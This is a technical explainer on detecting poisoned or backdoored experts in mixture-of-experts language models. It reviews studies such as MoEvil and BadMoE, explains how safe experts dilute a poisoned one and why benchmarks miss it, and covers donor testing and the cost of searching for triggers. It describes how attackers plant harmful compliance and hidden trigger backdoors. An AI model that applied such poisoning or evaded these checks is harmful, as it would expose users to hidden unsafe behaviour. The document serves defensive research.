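# Detecting poisoned experts in mixture-of-experts models when behaviour gives no sign of them

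## Frozen experts and how a poisoned one enters a model

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router network that picks a few of them to process each piece of input. Most mixture-of-experts language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The text is split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token is represented by a vector, which is a long list of numbers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward networks, the experts, where an ordinary transformer has one. This lets the model hold far more weights (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses on any single token.

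Because experts are separable, a developer can take them from models that other people trained and join them with a new router, keeping the experts' own weights frozen. This saves a great deal of money, but it also means that if a contributor trained an expert to do harm, that expert enters the finished model unchanged. Such a poisoned expert is hard to find because the finished model may answer ordinary test prompts just as a clean one would.

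### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Take a layer with $N$ experts. When a token's vector $x$ arrives, the router multiplies it by a matrix $W$ that has one row per expert, which produces one score $s_i$ for each expert. The router keeps the $k$ highest scores and drops the rest. A softmax then turns the surviving scores into positive weights that add up to 1: it raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. These are the gating weights. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gating weight:

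$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in T}e^{s_j}} & \text{if } i\in T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad s=Wx$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $T$ is the set of the $k$ experts with the highest scores. *Branch-Train-MiX* (Sukhbaatar, Golovneva et al., 2024) uses this form to build such models, and *MOEVIL* (Kim, Na et al., 2025) uses it to study how one expert can corrupt them. Both set $k=2$ by default.

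Suppose a layer has four experts and uses the two with the highest scores for each token. If the scores for some token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, the layer uses the first two experts. Since $e^{2.0}\approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.0}\approx 2.72$, their gating weights are $7.39/10.11 = 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 = 0.27$. The weights inside the other two experts could have any values without changing the layer's output for this token.

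If the third score rises to 1.5, the third expert displaces the second and gets a weight of $4.48/11.87 = 0.38$. The third expert's weight jumps from 0 at a score of 0.99 to 0.27 at a score of 1.01.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *BADMOE*, a study of backdoors in mixture-of-experts models, put the same point as an identity. If someone modifies expert $i$ so that its output on $x$ shifts by $\Delta_i(x)$, then the layer's output shifts by

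$$\Delta y=\sum_{i} g_i(x)\,\Delta_i(x),$$

where the sum runs over the modified experts. The shift can therefore never be larger than the combined gating weight of those experts times the largest of their individual shifts. A poisoned expert with weight 0 is inert, and one with weight 0.38 delivers 38% of its shift. This only covers the direct effect in one layer, for a given incoming vector and a given routing decision. A shifted output also changes what the later layers receive, and possibly which experts they select.

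Wang and colleagues describe a common alternative, used in DeepSeek's models, in which the router applies the softmax before selecting experts. With the scores above, the softmax over all four experts gives 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, and the router then keeps the first two. Soft routing skips the selection and runs every expert, so the third would have a weight of 0.14. Top-$k$ selection is therefore what reduces an expert's influence to exactly zero. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token regardless of the router, so a poisoned shared expert would never be idle.

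Each layer has its own router, which makes a new decision for every token. One of the models that Kim and colleagues built has 28 layers, so it makes 28 routing decisions per token. A donor model contributes a feed-forward network to every layer, and people often call this whole set of networks a single "expert". The standalone expert is the complete donor model, which can answer questions without the others.

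### Building a model out of other people's experts

Branch-Train-MiX, a method from Meta, shows the basic procedure. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made three copies of Llama-2 7B and trained them separately on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then used the feed-forward networks from these copies and the original model as four experts in each layer, and averaged the remaining weights, including attention. Finally, they trained the combined model on 80 billion tokens, during which the new routers learned which experts to send each token to.

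By default that last stage updates the experts too, but this seems to make little difference. In a shorter comparison, with 10 billion tokens of joint training, the model averaged 34.7 on five benchmarks with frozen experts and 34.6 with trainable ones. Sukhbaatar and colleagues took this to suggest that the experts had already learned enough on their own, and that joint training mostly benefits the router and the averaged attention weights.

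If freezing the experts does not reduce quality, a limited budget is a good reason to do it. Kim and colleagues assembled their four-expert models by training only the routers, on 5,000 examples. When they later made the experts in four of the 28 layers trainable as well, the number of trainable parameters rose by a factor of 3,512. A small company can do the first kind of training on hardware that is far too weak for the second.

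Some developers build a mixture of experts without any training. Arcee's *mergekit*, an open-source toolkit for combining language models, includes a script that assembles one from several ordinary models. According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (2024), the toolkit has helped people merge thousands of models, but that figure covers every kind of merging, and most of the toolkit's methods blend weights together instead of keeping experts separate. Enthusiasts call the mixtures frankenMoEs. In *Create Mixtures of Experts with MergeKit*, Maxime Labonne builds one from four public models based on Mistral-7B, for chat, code, mathematics and role-play, which he chose on benchmark scores, reputation and his own impressions. The script copied the attention weights from the chat model and the feed-forward networks from all four, and it derived the routers from five short sample prompts per expert (such as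 "python" and "algorithm" for the code model). The resulting model has 24.2 billion parameters. The procedure includes no training and no check on what the four models had been taught.

Newer designs accept experts from outside contributors. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) is designed for organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that hold valuable text but may not hand it over. Each data owner downloads a public model and builds a two-expert version of it. One expert is the public model's own feed-forward network, which stays frozen, as does attention. The other starts as a copy of that network and trains on the private data. The owner then sends back the trained expert and its row of the router matrix, and the coordinator stacks all the contributors' rows into one router. The scheme needs no joint training, although the router can be lightly tuned on public text. Deleting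 a row removes an expert. Shi and colleagues tested the scheme on seven collections they assembled themselves as stand-ins for closed data, so all the contributors in their experiments were, in effect, honest.

An inspector cannot check the training data for poison, because this arrangement is designed to keep each contributor's data private. The contributor also trains the router row that determines when the expert is selected, which is more control than Kim and colleagues give their attacker. The router scores are hard to compare, because each contributor trains against the public expert and never against the other contributors' experts. *DistMoE* (2026), which builds on the same scheme, attributes a further mismatch to the public expert's row, which no one trains on public data, and concludes that scores from different contributors are not comparable at all. An expert may therefore receive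 more tokens than it should because of an accident of training rather than poisoning. *MetaMoE* (2026) returns control of the router to the coordinator. Contributors train only feed-forward networks, and the router is trained later on proxy data that stand in for the private sets.

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) present the most ambitious of these designs in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They applied the modular approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They trained separate experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, added a frozen expert that preserves the original model's abilities, and then trained only the router, for which 5% of the fine-tuning data was enough. The combined model scored 49.1 on their benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for an ordinary model retrained on all the new instruction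 data and 50.5 for a more thorough retraining that also repeated an earlier stage. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and hardly changed the other scores. This would appeal to developers because they can upgrade one ability at a time without changing the other experts, but each replacement could also introduce a poisoned expert.

These recipes differ in how far they confine a contributor's influence to the experts. mergekit takes the attention weights from a single base model, and FlexOlmo freezes them. Branch-Train-MiX averages the attention weights of all donors, and Morrison and colleagues average the shared weights that diverged during training. In the last two cases, a poisoned donor would also leave a diluted trace outside its own experts.

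The word "frozen" has two meanings here. In the first, an expert stays fixed during assembly. The developer trains the router, and perhaps puts the finished model through safety training, without changing the expert. Users then run the weights the supplier uploaded, and an inspector who still has the supplier's file can study the same feed-forward weights in the model they came from. In the second meaning, which Wang and colleagues use, the model stays fixed after release. Their attacker has already altered some experts, and the model then runs with its ordinary router, out of the attacker's reach. Those experts were not frozen in the first sense, because the attack changed them, and there is no supplier's file to go back to.

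### Two routes in, and two kinds of poison

Kim and colleagues study an attacker who supplies a poisoned expert. The attacker fine-tunes a model for a useful task, such as mathematics, and also trains it to comply with harmful requests. The attacker then uploads it to Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models, and advertises its scores, and a developer who is collecting experts picks it. The attacker knows that feed-forward networks will become experts, but does not know the router's design and has no access to the process after the upload. Only one expert is poisoned and the others are safe, which is the hardest case for the attacker. The poisoned model must also be good at its advertised task, or no one would adopt it.

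Wang and colleagues study an attacker who downloads the weights of a finished, open mixture-of-experts model, modifies a few experts, and publishes the result as a harmless or improved version. Kim and colleagues object that such an attack requires access to the training of the mixture-of-experts model, which limits its practical relevance. This objection seems right for a company's private model but is much weaker for an open one, because anybody can download the weights and continue the training. Wang and colleagues also point to earlier work that found a probably backdoored transformer among the public files on Hugging Face.

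The number of candidates an inspector must consider depends on how the poisoned expert entered the model. A model with four experts in each of 28 layers contains 112 feed-forward networks. If these came from four donors, one of them poisoned, the inspector has four candidates. Someone who alters a finished model of the same shape can pick any of the 112 networks, or any of the 6,216 pairs. An attacker can also change parts of the model outside the experts. The attack of Wang and colleagues adjusts attention as well but leaves the router's weights unchanged, so an inspector who compared only the routers of the original and altered models would find no difference.

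The poison takes two main forms. One is general harmful compliance, where the expert has learned to answer requests that a safe model refuses, even when the request has no special wording. Researchers measure this with a harmfulness score, the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a classifier (a second model trained to recognise harmful text) labels harmful. The other is a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a rare word or short phrase. A backdoored model might classify film reviews correctly but call any review containing the trigger positive. Wang and colleagues also tested backdoors that make a model refuse legitimate requests or slant its opinions. The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate, the percentage of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output.

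These two forms are hidden in different ways. The router and the safe experts that share in the output can hide harmful compliance, but it is visible to anyone who puts harmful requests to the poisoned expert while that expert determines the answer. A backdoor is hidden because the inspector doesn't know the trigger, and it would stay hidden even if the poisoned expert processed every token of every test.

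Kim and colleagues study a supplier who causes harmful compliance, and Wang and colleagues study an altered model with a backdoor, but other combinations are possible. A supplier could plant a backdoor in a donor model, though without control of the router they couldn't ensure that the triggered tokens reach the right expert. This combination seems the hardest for an inspector to detect because both kinds of concealment would apply.

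A poisoned expert is by definition one that somebody trained to misbehave, but Kim and colleagues note that many public models are unsafe without any malice, because their makers started from a base model that never had safety training. A test for harmful compliance cannot distinguish deliberate poisoning from missing safety training, though a developer who is about to deploy the model probably does not need that distinction.

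### What an inspector can ask, and with what in hand

"Detecting a poisoned expert" can refer to three separate tasks:

1. Is the model poisoned? The answer is a yes or a no about the model as a whole.
2. Which expert is responsible? The answer is a location: a supplier's set of experts, or particular experts in particular layers.
3. Is this input activating the fault? The answer concerns a single request, while the model is running.

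A method that works well for one of these questions may be useless for another. If the answer to the first is yes, the developer has enough reason to withhold the model but still doesn't know which supplier to drop. To keep the rest of the model, the developer needs to answer the second. The third can sometimes be answered even when the first two can't. For example, a monitor can detect that a request has put the model into an abnormal state and block the response, even if nobody knows which expert was at fault. Only the third question has to be answered again for every request, so the work of answering it continues for as long as the model is in use.

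An inspector's options depend on their level of access. With the least access, they can only send prompts and read the text that comes back. With the weights of the assembled model, they can also read the router's scores, record what each expert produces, and switch experts off. The next level is access to the standalone donor model, which has no router or safe neighbouring experts to mask its behaviour. For designs like FlexOlmo, an inspector can reconstruct something close to this by joining the contributed expert to the public model in the same two-expert arrangement that the contributor used for training.

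Last, the inspector may have a clean reference, which is a trusted version of the same weights or of the base model they came from. Its usefulness depends on what the supplier claims. If the file is supposed to be an exact copy of a public release, the inspector can check that in seconds by comparing checksums. But a supplier of experts claims to have fine-tuned a base model, and so does anyone who offers an "improved version" of a finished one. Honest fine-tuning changes weights too, so the inspector has to find out whether any of the differences from the reference come from poisoning.

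| Inspector | Outputs | Weights | Standalone experts | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer assembling a model from public donors | yes | yes | yes | usually the donors' base model |
| User who downloads a finished model | yes | yes | rarely | the original release, if there is one |
| Customer of a hosted service | yes | no | no | no |

The developer in the first row is by far the best placed, with every form of access and the fewest experts to suspect. Kim and colleagues accept that vetting each donor and rejecting the unsafe ones would be a fundamental solution for this developer. But many unsafe models are also very good at their tasks, so a strict filter would lose much of the ability that made public experts attractive. Repeating safety training for every donor would use up the savings from reusing them.

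## Why a poisoned expert can pass ordinary tests

A developer who wants to avoid those drawbacks could leave the donors alone and test only the assembled model, using benchmarks to measure its abilities and a list of harmful requests to check its safety. Kim and colleagues built models on which this plan would have failed. They started from two small public models that already had safety training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They made four experts from each by fine-tuning copies on 100,000 examples of mathematics, code, commonsense reasoning or biomedical questions. They then poisoned the mathematics expert, froze all four, and trained a router that sends each token to two experts.

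Kim and colleagues measured harmfulness with AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, and used a classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, to judge each response. The honest Llama experts scored between 0 and 1.35 when tested alone. Kim and colleagues then compared three ways of poisoning the mathematics expert. The preference baseline trains the expert to prefer harmful answers to safe ones, and the imitation baseline trains it to copy harmful answers. Their own method, MoEvil, also changes the expert so that a router is more likely to select it while the model is writing a harmful answer. All three poisoned Llama experts, tested alone, gave harmful responses to more than 96% of the requests.

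The preference baseline had almost no effect in the assembled Llama model. Its expert alone scores 96.73 (503 harmful responses out of 520), but the model that contains it scores 0.77 (4 responses), and a model with four honest experts scores 0.58 (3 responses). Chance, or one misjudgement by the classifier, could easily produce a difference of one response, so an inspector who ran this test would have no reason to suspect the model. MoEvil's expert is much easier to detect with this test. It scores 96.54 alone, and the assembled model still scores 79.42 (413 responses).

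The Qwen results are less clear-cut. The preference baseline scores 98.46 alone and 6.15 in the assembled model, while the clean assembled model scores 2.50. That difference, 32 harmful responses compared with 13, is probably too large to be chance. But a developer who has unknowingly used a poisoned expert has no clean version of the assembled model to compare with, and 6.15 doesn't look suspicious by itself, since the clean Qwen commonsense expert scores 7.69.

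### How safe experts dilute a poisoned one

A poisoned expert loses influence in an assembled model because the router may not select it, and when it does, a safe expert usually contributes to the same output.

Whether a router sends a harmful request to an ordinary poisoned expert is largely a matter of chance. The routers in these experiments learned from examples of the four tasks and some general instructions, none of which were harmful requests. They were not trained to send harmful requests to any particular expert, so their choice is a by-product of what they learned about mathematics, code and the other training material.

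Mixing explains why the score can fall almost to zero instead of falling in proportion to the expert's gating weight. Take a simplified case with one layer and two selected experts, where the next token will begin either a refusal or a compliant answer. The safe expert favours the refusal by a margin $a$, and the poisoned expert favours compliance by a margin $b$. If the poisoned expert has gating weight $w$, compliance wins when

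$$w\,b>(1-w)\,a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad w>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If the two experts have equal margins, the poisoned expert needs more than half of the weight to determine the answer, so 0.38 is never enough. If its margin is twice the safe expert's, it needs only a third of the weight, and 0.38 is enough. These thresholds are only an illustration, because a real model repeats the mixing in 28 layers and later layers transform the output of earlier ones. But they show how a small change in routing could turn refusals into harmful answers.

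The first few tokens of a response matter most because each new token depends on those before it. A response that opens by agreeing to a harmful request tends to continue as a harmful answer, even if safe experts dominate afterwards. MoEvil exploits this by raising the poisoned expert's share of the opening tokens, which leaves a pattern in the router that an inspector can look for.

Kim and colleagues also removed the effect of expert selection by giving every expert an equal share of the output. They compared MoEvil's expert with a version not trained to prefer harmful answers. The two were about equally harmful alone, but the gap between them widened as more safe experts were added to the average. A standalone score close to 100 is therefore a poor guide to how much of the harm will remain in a mixture.

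Adding safe experts one at a time makes the dilution easy to see. The preference baseline falls from 96.73 alone to 19.62 when the code expert joins, 3.46 when the commonsense expert joins as well, and 0.77 with all four. MoEvil's expert resists this much better and still produces a score of 54.62 in a model with six experts. The result also depends on the kind of router and on which safe experts are present, as these harmfulness scores for the Llama models show:

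| Assembled model | All experts honest | Preference baseline | Imitation baseline | MoEvil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four experts, two per token | 0.58 | 0.77 | 51.92 | 79.42 |
| The same, router trained without load balancing | 0.58 | 21.92 | 38.27 | 65.00 |
| One expert per token, chosen by sampling | 0 | 25.96 | 3.46 | 32.88 |
| All four experts for every token | 0.19 | 13.85 | 17.12 | 64.04 |
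| Two per token, no code expert | 0.96 | 58.46 | 3.65 | 82.69 |
| Two per token, no commonsense expert | 0.19 | 1.15 | 63.85 | 69.42 |
| Two per token, no biomedical expert | 0.58 | 3.46 | 52.50 | 79.23 |

(Load balancing is a part of router training that encourages an even spread of tokens over the experts.)

The preference baseline looked harmless in the default model, where it scored 0.77, but it scores 58.46 when the code expert is absent. Kim and colleagues explain that the safe code expert was taking tokens that would otherwise have gone to the poisoned one. A code expert does not always protect a model, however, since the imitation baseline drops from 51.92 to 3.65 when the code expert is absent. Kim and colleagues give a single figure for each configuration and do not report how much it varies between training runs, so the smaller differences in the table may mean little, but the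 preference baseline's rise is too large to dismiss for that reason.

A safety test of an assembled model therefore covers only the combination of experts tested. Suppose a developer tests the default model, finds four harmful responses, releases it, and later removes the code expert to save memory. The poisoned file hasn't changed, yet the model now complies with more than half of the harmful requests. Designs that let contributors withdraw, such as FlexOlmo, could have the same problem when an honest contributor leaves. Developers who rely on these tests would have to repeat them after every such change.

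Even MoEvil's method doesn't always produce a visible fault. When Kim and colleagues applied it to the biomedical expert instead of the mathematics expert, the assembled Llama model scored only 4.62.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* offers some indirect support for dilution. It examines how fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. After fine-tuning on insecure code and unsafe medical advice, sparser mixture-of-experts models, which use a smaller fraction of their weights per token, misbehaved less on unrelated subjects. However, the comparison covers only three models, each from a different maker, and they differ in much more than sparsity. The models themselves were also fine-tuned, whereas Kim and colleagues insert one frozen expert among safe ones.

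### Why capability scores hardly move

Developers choose an expert for its ability, so they will certainly test that. The honest Llama mathematics expert solves 80.8% of 1,000 school mathematics problems, and MoEvil's version solves 80.1%. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, which is the typical size of the error from having drawn those particular questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{1000}}\approx0.013,$$

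or about 1.3 percentage points. The fall of 0.7 points is roughly half of that. If the two experts answered separate sets of questions, the error on the difference would be larger still, about 1.8 points.

Giving both experts the same questions makes the comparison more sensitive, because only the questions on which they disagree affect the difference in their scores. The poisoned expert solved seven fewer problems in total. That gap would be distinguishable from chance only if the two experts disagreed on about ten problems or fewer, and two separately trained models would probably disagree on many more.

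A longer test would not solve the problem either. If the poisoned expert and an honest version of it answered separate sets of questions, each would need about 26,000 questions before a 0.7-point drop reached twice its standard error. The inspector would also need that honest version, which the supplier has probably never published. The supplier can also run the benchmark before uploading and weaken the poisoning until the drop is small enough to pass.

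Even a real drop in benchmark scores would be weak evidence of poisoning, because honest fine-tuning causes much larger drops. The honest Llama biomedical expert solves only 22.3% of the mathematics problems, while the other three honest experts solve between 65.3% and 80.8%. An inspector who rejected experts for unusual benchmark results would reject this honest expert before the poisoned one.

The assembled models look just as normal. Kim and colleagues divide a model's score on each of four tasks by the honest specialist's score on that task, then average the results. The clean Llama model averages 95.66% and the one with MoEvil's expert averages 96.41%. The poisoned model is slightly better at mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning, but slightly worse at biomedical questions.

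Qwen's code scores are a possible exception. The clean Qwen model solves 70.12% of the programming problems and the one with MoEvil's expert solves 63.41%. That is a difference of only 11 problems out of 164, which could be chance. But Kim and colleagues tried three kinds of poisoning with four kinds of router, and the poisoned Qwen model scored lower on code than its clean counterpart in 11 of the 12 comparisons and the same in the other. These comparisons reuse the same experts and problems, so they are far from independent, and the pattern does not appear in Llama. Still, poisoning a mathematics expert may have made Qwen worse at programming. A developer with no clean Qwen model to compare against would only see a model that is somewhat weak at programming.

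### Backdoors and clean accuracy

In the latest version of their paper, Wang and colleagues put backdoors into three open mixture-of-experts models: Mixtral, OLMoE and DeepSeek-MoE. In each model they altered two experts in a single layer, using training data in which 1% of the examples contained the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. They tested the attack on six tasks. Four are classification tasks (two sets of film reviews, news topics, and emotions in tweets), and in the other two the backdoor makes the model insult the user or refuse a legitimate request.

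The backdoors worked on most tasks. Averaged over three training runs, the attack success rate was between 97.8% and 100% for every model on every task except the tweets, where it was 61.6% for Mixtral, 76.3% for OLMoE and 92.6% for DeepSeek-MoE. The tweet results for Mixtral and OLMoE varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of nearly 20 points.

To measure how the backdoor affects ordinary accuracy, Wang and colleagues trained a clean version of each model with the same data, random seed, trainable parts and training budget, but no poisoned examples. This is a better control than the original model because fine-tuning on a task changes accuracy even without poisoned data. In 11 of the 12 classification comparisons, the average accuracies of the backdoored and clean versions differed by at most 0.8 points. In the other, OLMoE on one set of film reviews, the backdoored version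 scored 7.9 points higher, apparently because the clean runs were erratic. For the two tasks that produce free text, a language model rated the helpfulness of answers to trigger-free prompts from 1 to 10, and the average ratings for the two versions differed by at most 0.13.

Broader tests revealed little more. On a general knowledge test, the backdoored OLMoE scored between 0.3 and 0.9 points below its clean counterpart in each of four subject groups, and it solved 22 of 164 programming problems where the clean version solved 24. To check whether the backdoor that inserts an insult would go off by accident, Wang and colleagues gave each model 2,464 inputs without the trigger, including code, chat, long documents and text in 15 languages. Mixtral and OLMoE never produced the insult, and DeepSeek-MoE produced it once. For Mixtral and OLMoE, the true rate on comparable inputs is therefore unlikely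 to exceed 0.16%, though the rate could differ on other kinds of text.

A test that exercises every expert would still miss the backdoor, because the altered experts can behave normally while processing ordinary text. The attack picks experts that the target task seldom uses. To test whether this rare use hides the backdoor by diluting its effect, Wang and colleagues altered two OLMoE experts that are rarely active on ordinary instructions but are the two most active in summarising conversations. The summaries were as good as the clean version's, and the trigger still worked on 499 of 500 instructions. Forcing 200 clean prompts through the altered experts of each model did not produce the attacker's output either.

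Ordinary tests do catch clumsier attacks. Wang and colleagues adapted BadEdit, an earlier method, to edit all of the selectable experts in one layer. On Mixtral, this cut accuracy on the two sets of film reviews from about 97% to 52.4% and 50.7%, hardly better than guessing between positive and negative, and any developer who ran the benchmark would have noticed. Passing such a test therefore rules out some attacks, but not one that changes only a few experts and preserves ordinary accuracy.

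Wang and colleagues' attack also alters attention, so its fault is not confined to the experts. The altered experts still seem to be necessary, since the backdoor stopped working when Wang and colleagues restored clean expert weights and left the altered attention in place. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports that contaminated training of OLMoE's routers alone, with every expert frozen, produced triggered behaviour about 99.8% of the time while preserving clean accuracy. All the experts in such a model would match their original files exactly.

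### Where the fault shows

The term "behavioural signature" needs care in these cases, because a model can lack one in one test and have an obvious one in another. The table's figures for the first five cases are harmfulness scores.

| Where the fault shows | Case | Standalone expert | Assembled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone expert only | Preference baseline, Llama | 96.73 | 0.77 (clean: 0.58) |
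| Standalone expert, and faintly in the assembled model | Preference baseline, Qwen | 98.46 | 6.15 (clean: 2.50) |
| Both | Imitation baseline, Llama | 96.15 | 51.92 (clean: 0.58) |
| Both | MoEvil, Llama | 96.54 | 79.42 (clean: 0.58) |
| Both | MoEvil, Qwen | 98.27 | 64.04 (clean: 2.50) |
| Only with a trigger | Altered experts and attention (Wang and colleagues) | none exists | attack success of 97.8% to 100% on five of six tasks; at most 1 accidental activation in 2,464 inputs |
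| Only with a trigger | Altered routers, OLMoE | experts unchanged | triggered behaviour in about 99.8% of cases; clean accuracy preserved |

MoEvil's expert is the most dangerous of the donated ones, but it is easy to catch. It passes only tests of ability. When tested alone, it complies with nearly every harmful request, so a handful of requests would expose it. The assembled model fails the same test. The preference baseline does much less damage in the default Llama model, and there an inspector would have to test the donor alone to find it. Poisoning that causes harmful compliance therefore goes unnoticed only if the inspector never tests the donor alone or never asks it for anything harmful.

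The claim is much stronger for backdoors. Wang and colleagues alter a finished model, so there is no donor to test separately. Ordinary prompts reveal almost no sign of the backdoor in the assembled model. A donor model with a backdoor could look just as clean when tested alone, though neither study built one.

Combining experts might also create a fault that was weak or absent in the individual experts. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced such a fault by merging the weights of ordinary models. The merged models had harmfulness scores of 71.9 to 85.4. However, some of the altered models already scored clearly higher than before when tested alone, with one rising from 1.0 to 23.3.

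### What deployment adds

Once a model is in use, an inspector usually has less information than someone who watched its training, and may not have the training data. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, one training example in a hundred paired the same trigger with the attacker's chosen output. An inspector could search the data for such repetitions, but not if the supplier publishes only the weights. Testing more ordinary prompts helps only if one of them happens to contain the secret trigger.

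Live traffic contains the trigger whenever an attacker uses it, but almost all other inputs are harmless. The backdoored Mixtral that classifies news topics with 92.5% accuracy makes about 75 mistakes per 1,000 articles without any trigger. If one article in 1,000 contains the trigger, the backdoor adds at most one more mistake, which looks like the others. Wang and colleagues tried to separate triggered from ordinary inputs by grouping the model's internal states. Their method was ineffective when 1% to 5% of inputs contained the trigger and became reliable from 10% upwards. An attacker who uses a backdoor sparingly would stay far below 10%, and the operator doesn't know the proportion in advance.

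Users are unlikely to report harmful compliance. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions and receives them has little reason to complain, so the operator will find out only by scanning the requests or responses.

Finally, a frozen model gives the inspector no weight changes to observe. Checkpoints saved during training show which experts change, how fast, and after which data, but a deployed file contains only the final weights. If later safety training also leaves the experts frozen, it adds no information about how they respond to correction. However, because a frozen expert's weights do not change, an inspector can run a slow check offline, and its findings about the standalone expert remain valid as long as the file is unchanged. Findings about the assembled model remain valid only until the developer changes the router or another expert.

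## Testing each expert's behaviour, and how many prompts it takes

A developer who still has the complete donor models should test each one alone before combining them. The donors and their base model should all get the same harmful requests and task questions, and so should the assembled model once the router exists. Kim and colleagues used a list of 520 harmful requests. Running that list on four donors, their base model and the assembled model produces 3,120 responses, which is a small job for models with three billion weights.

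Every model answers the same prompts, so the developer can compare the scores directly. If a donor complies with harmful requests and the assembled model refuses them, safe experts are probably diluting the donor's influence, and a later change to the model could undo that. If every donor refuses and the assembled model complies, the fault probably lies in the router, the shared weights or the way the experts are combined. The task questions act as a control for loading errors. A donor that the developer has loaded wrongly could produce gibberish and still get a perfect safety score, because a harm classifier will usually pass gibberish as safe.

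A first pass needs far fewer than 520 requests. Suppose the developer draws 50 at random and rejects any donor that complies with ten or more. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the highest compliance rate for an unpoisoned expert was 7.69%, and the test would wrongly reject a donor with that rate about 0.4% of the time. A donor that complied with 40% of requests would pass about once in a thousand tests, and the poisoned experts, which complied with more than 96%, would practically never pass.

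A supplier could try to stay below the threshold by poisoning the expert more weakly, but dilution would then probably remove more of the harm. It would do better to make the expert comply with requests on only one subject, such as forged documents. If five of the 520 requests concern that subject, the donor's overall score rises by less than one point. The developer should therefore use several requests per subject and score each subject separately.

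The developer also has to keep the settings and the wording fixed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five public safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. So a developer who sampled many responses and rejected any donor that failed even once would reject honest donors too.

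Harmless rewording matters about as much. For one request to the model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful response at about one in a million. The worst of 25 paraphrases raised it to 19%. Two donors could therefore get very different scores if their requests are worded differently, even if they were trained identically.

### When only the expert layers are available

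An inspector who has only the expert's feed-forward networks can't prompt them on their own, because they have no attention or output layer. The inspector can instead use them to replace the feed-forward networks in the corresponding layers of the base model. This only makes sense if the expert started from that base model and has the same dimensions.

Two controls are worth running. The first is to put the base model's own networks through the same procedure, which should reproduce its original answers exactly. The second is to check that the hybrid is still good at the expert's advertised task, because if a mathematics expert can't do mathematics in the hybrid, its refusals mean little.

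The hybrid lacks the donor's attention weights, which the supplier trained together with the feed-forward networks and which may contain some of the poisoning. If the base model refuses harmful requests and the hybrid complies, that is strong evidence against the expert. A clean result is weaker evidence that the expert is safe, and it is most informative when the developer plans to use the base model's attention anyway, as in FlexOlmo. If the developer averages the donors' attention weights instead, the assembled model contains a share of the donor's attention that the hybrid lacks. An inspector who has the assembled model can test one donor's experts with the attention they will run with by fixing those experts' gating weight at 1 in every layer.

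Neither approach works well on models whose experts were all trained together, like those Wang and colleagues attacked, because each expert has only done part of the work. Sending every token through a single expert may produce poor text even if nobody has tampered with that expert.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a donor gives $n$ responses and none of them is harmful. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean responses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability drops to 5%:

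$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so $0.05^{1/n}\approx e^{-3/n}$, which is close to $1-3/n$ when $n$ is large. For 520 clean responses, the limit is 0.57%. A donor with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of tests of that size.

The number of prompts grows in proportion to the rarity of the failure:

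| Failure rate to rule out | Clean responses needed | Time at 100 responses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 8.3 hours |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 347 days |

The limit is a little higher in real tests. If the classifier detects only 80% of harmful responses, the limit for 520 prompts rises to 0.72%. If the model fails three times, as the clean assembled Llama model did, the limit is about 1.5%.

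The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the requests the model will face. A public list of harmful requests isn't a random sample of those, so strictly the limit covers only requests similar to the ones on the list. This is tolerable when testing for general harmful compliance, because an expert that complies with most harmful requests will comply with most of those on any sensible list.

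The assumption fails for a backdoor because ordinary prompts lack the trigger. Three million clean responses would put a correct upper limit of one in a million on the rate of harmful output in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows the trigger could still get the harmful output on the first try.

### Searching for a trigger by trial

An inspector could try possible triggers instead of ordinary prompts. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the trigger is two tokens in a fixed order, there are $32{,}000^2$, or about 1.02 billion, pairs to try. Trying them all at 100 prompts a second takes 118 days, and on average the search finds the trigger halfway through. Picking pairs at random is slower because some pairs get repeated, and it has only a 63% chance of finding the trigger within 118 days.

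The time needed to try every possible trigger rises steeply with the trigger's length, from a little over five minutes for one token to about 10,400 years for three. A larger vocabulary also lengthens the search, since four times as many tokens means 16 times as many pairs.

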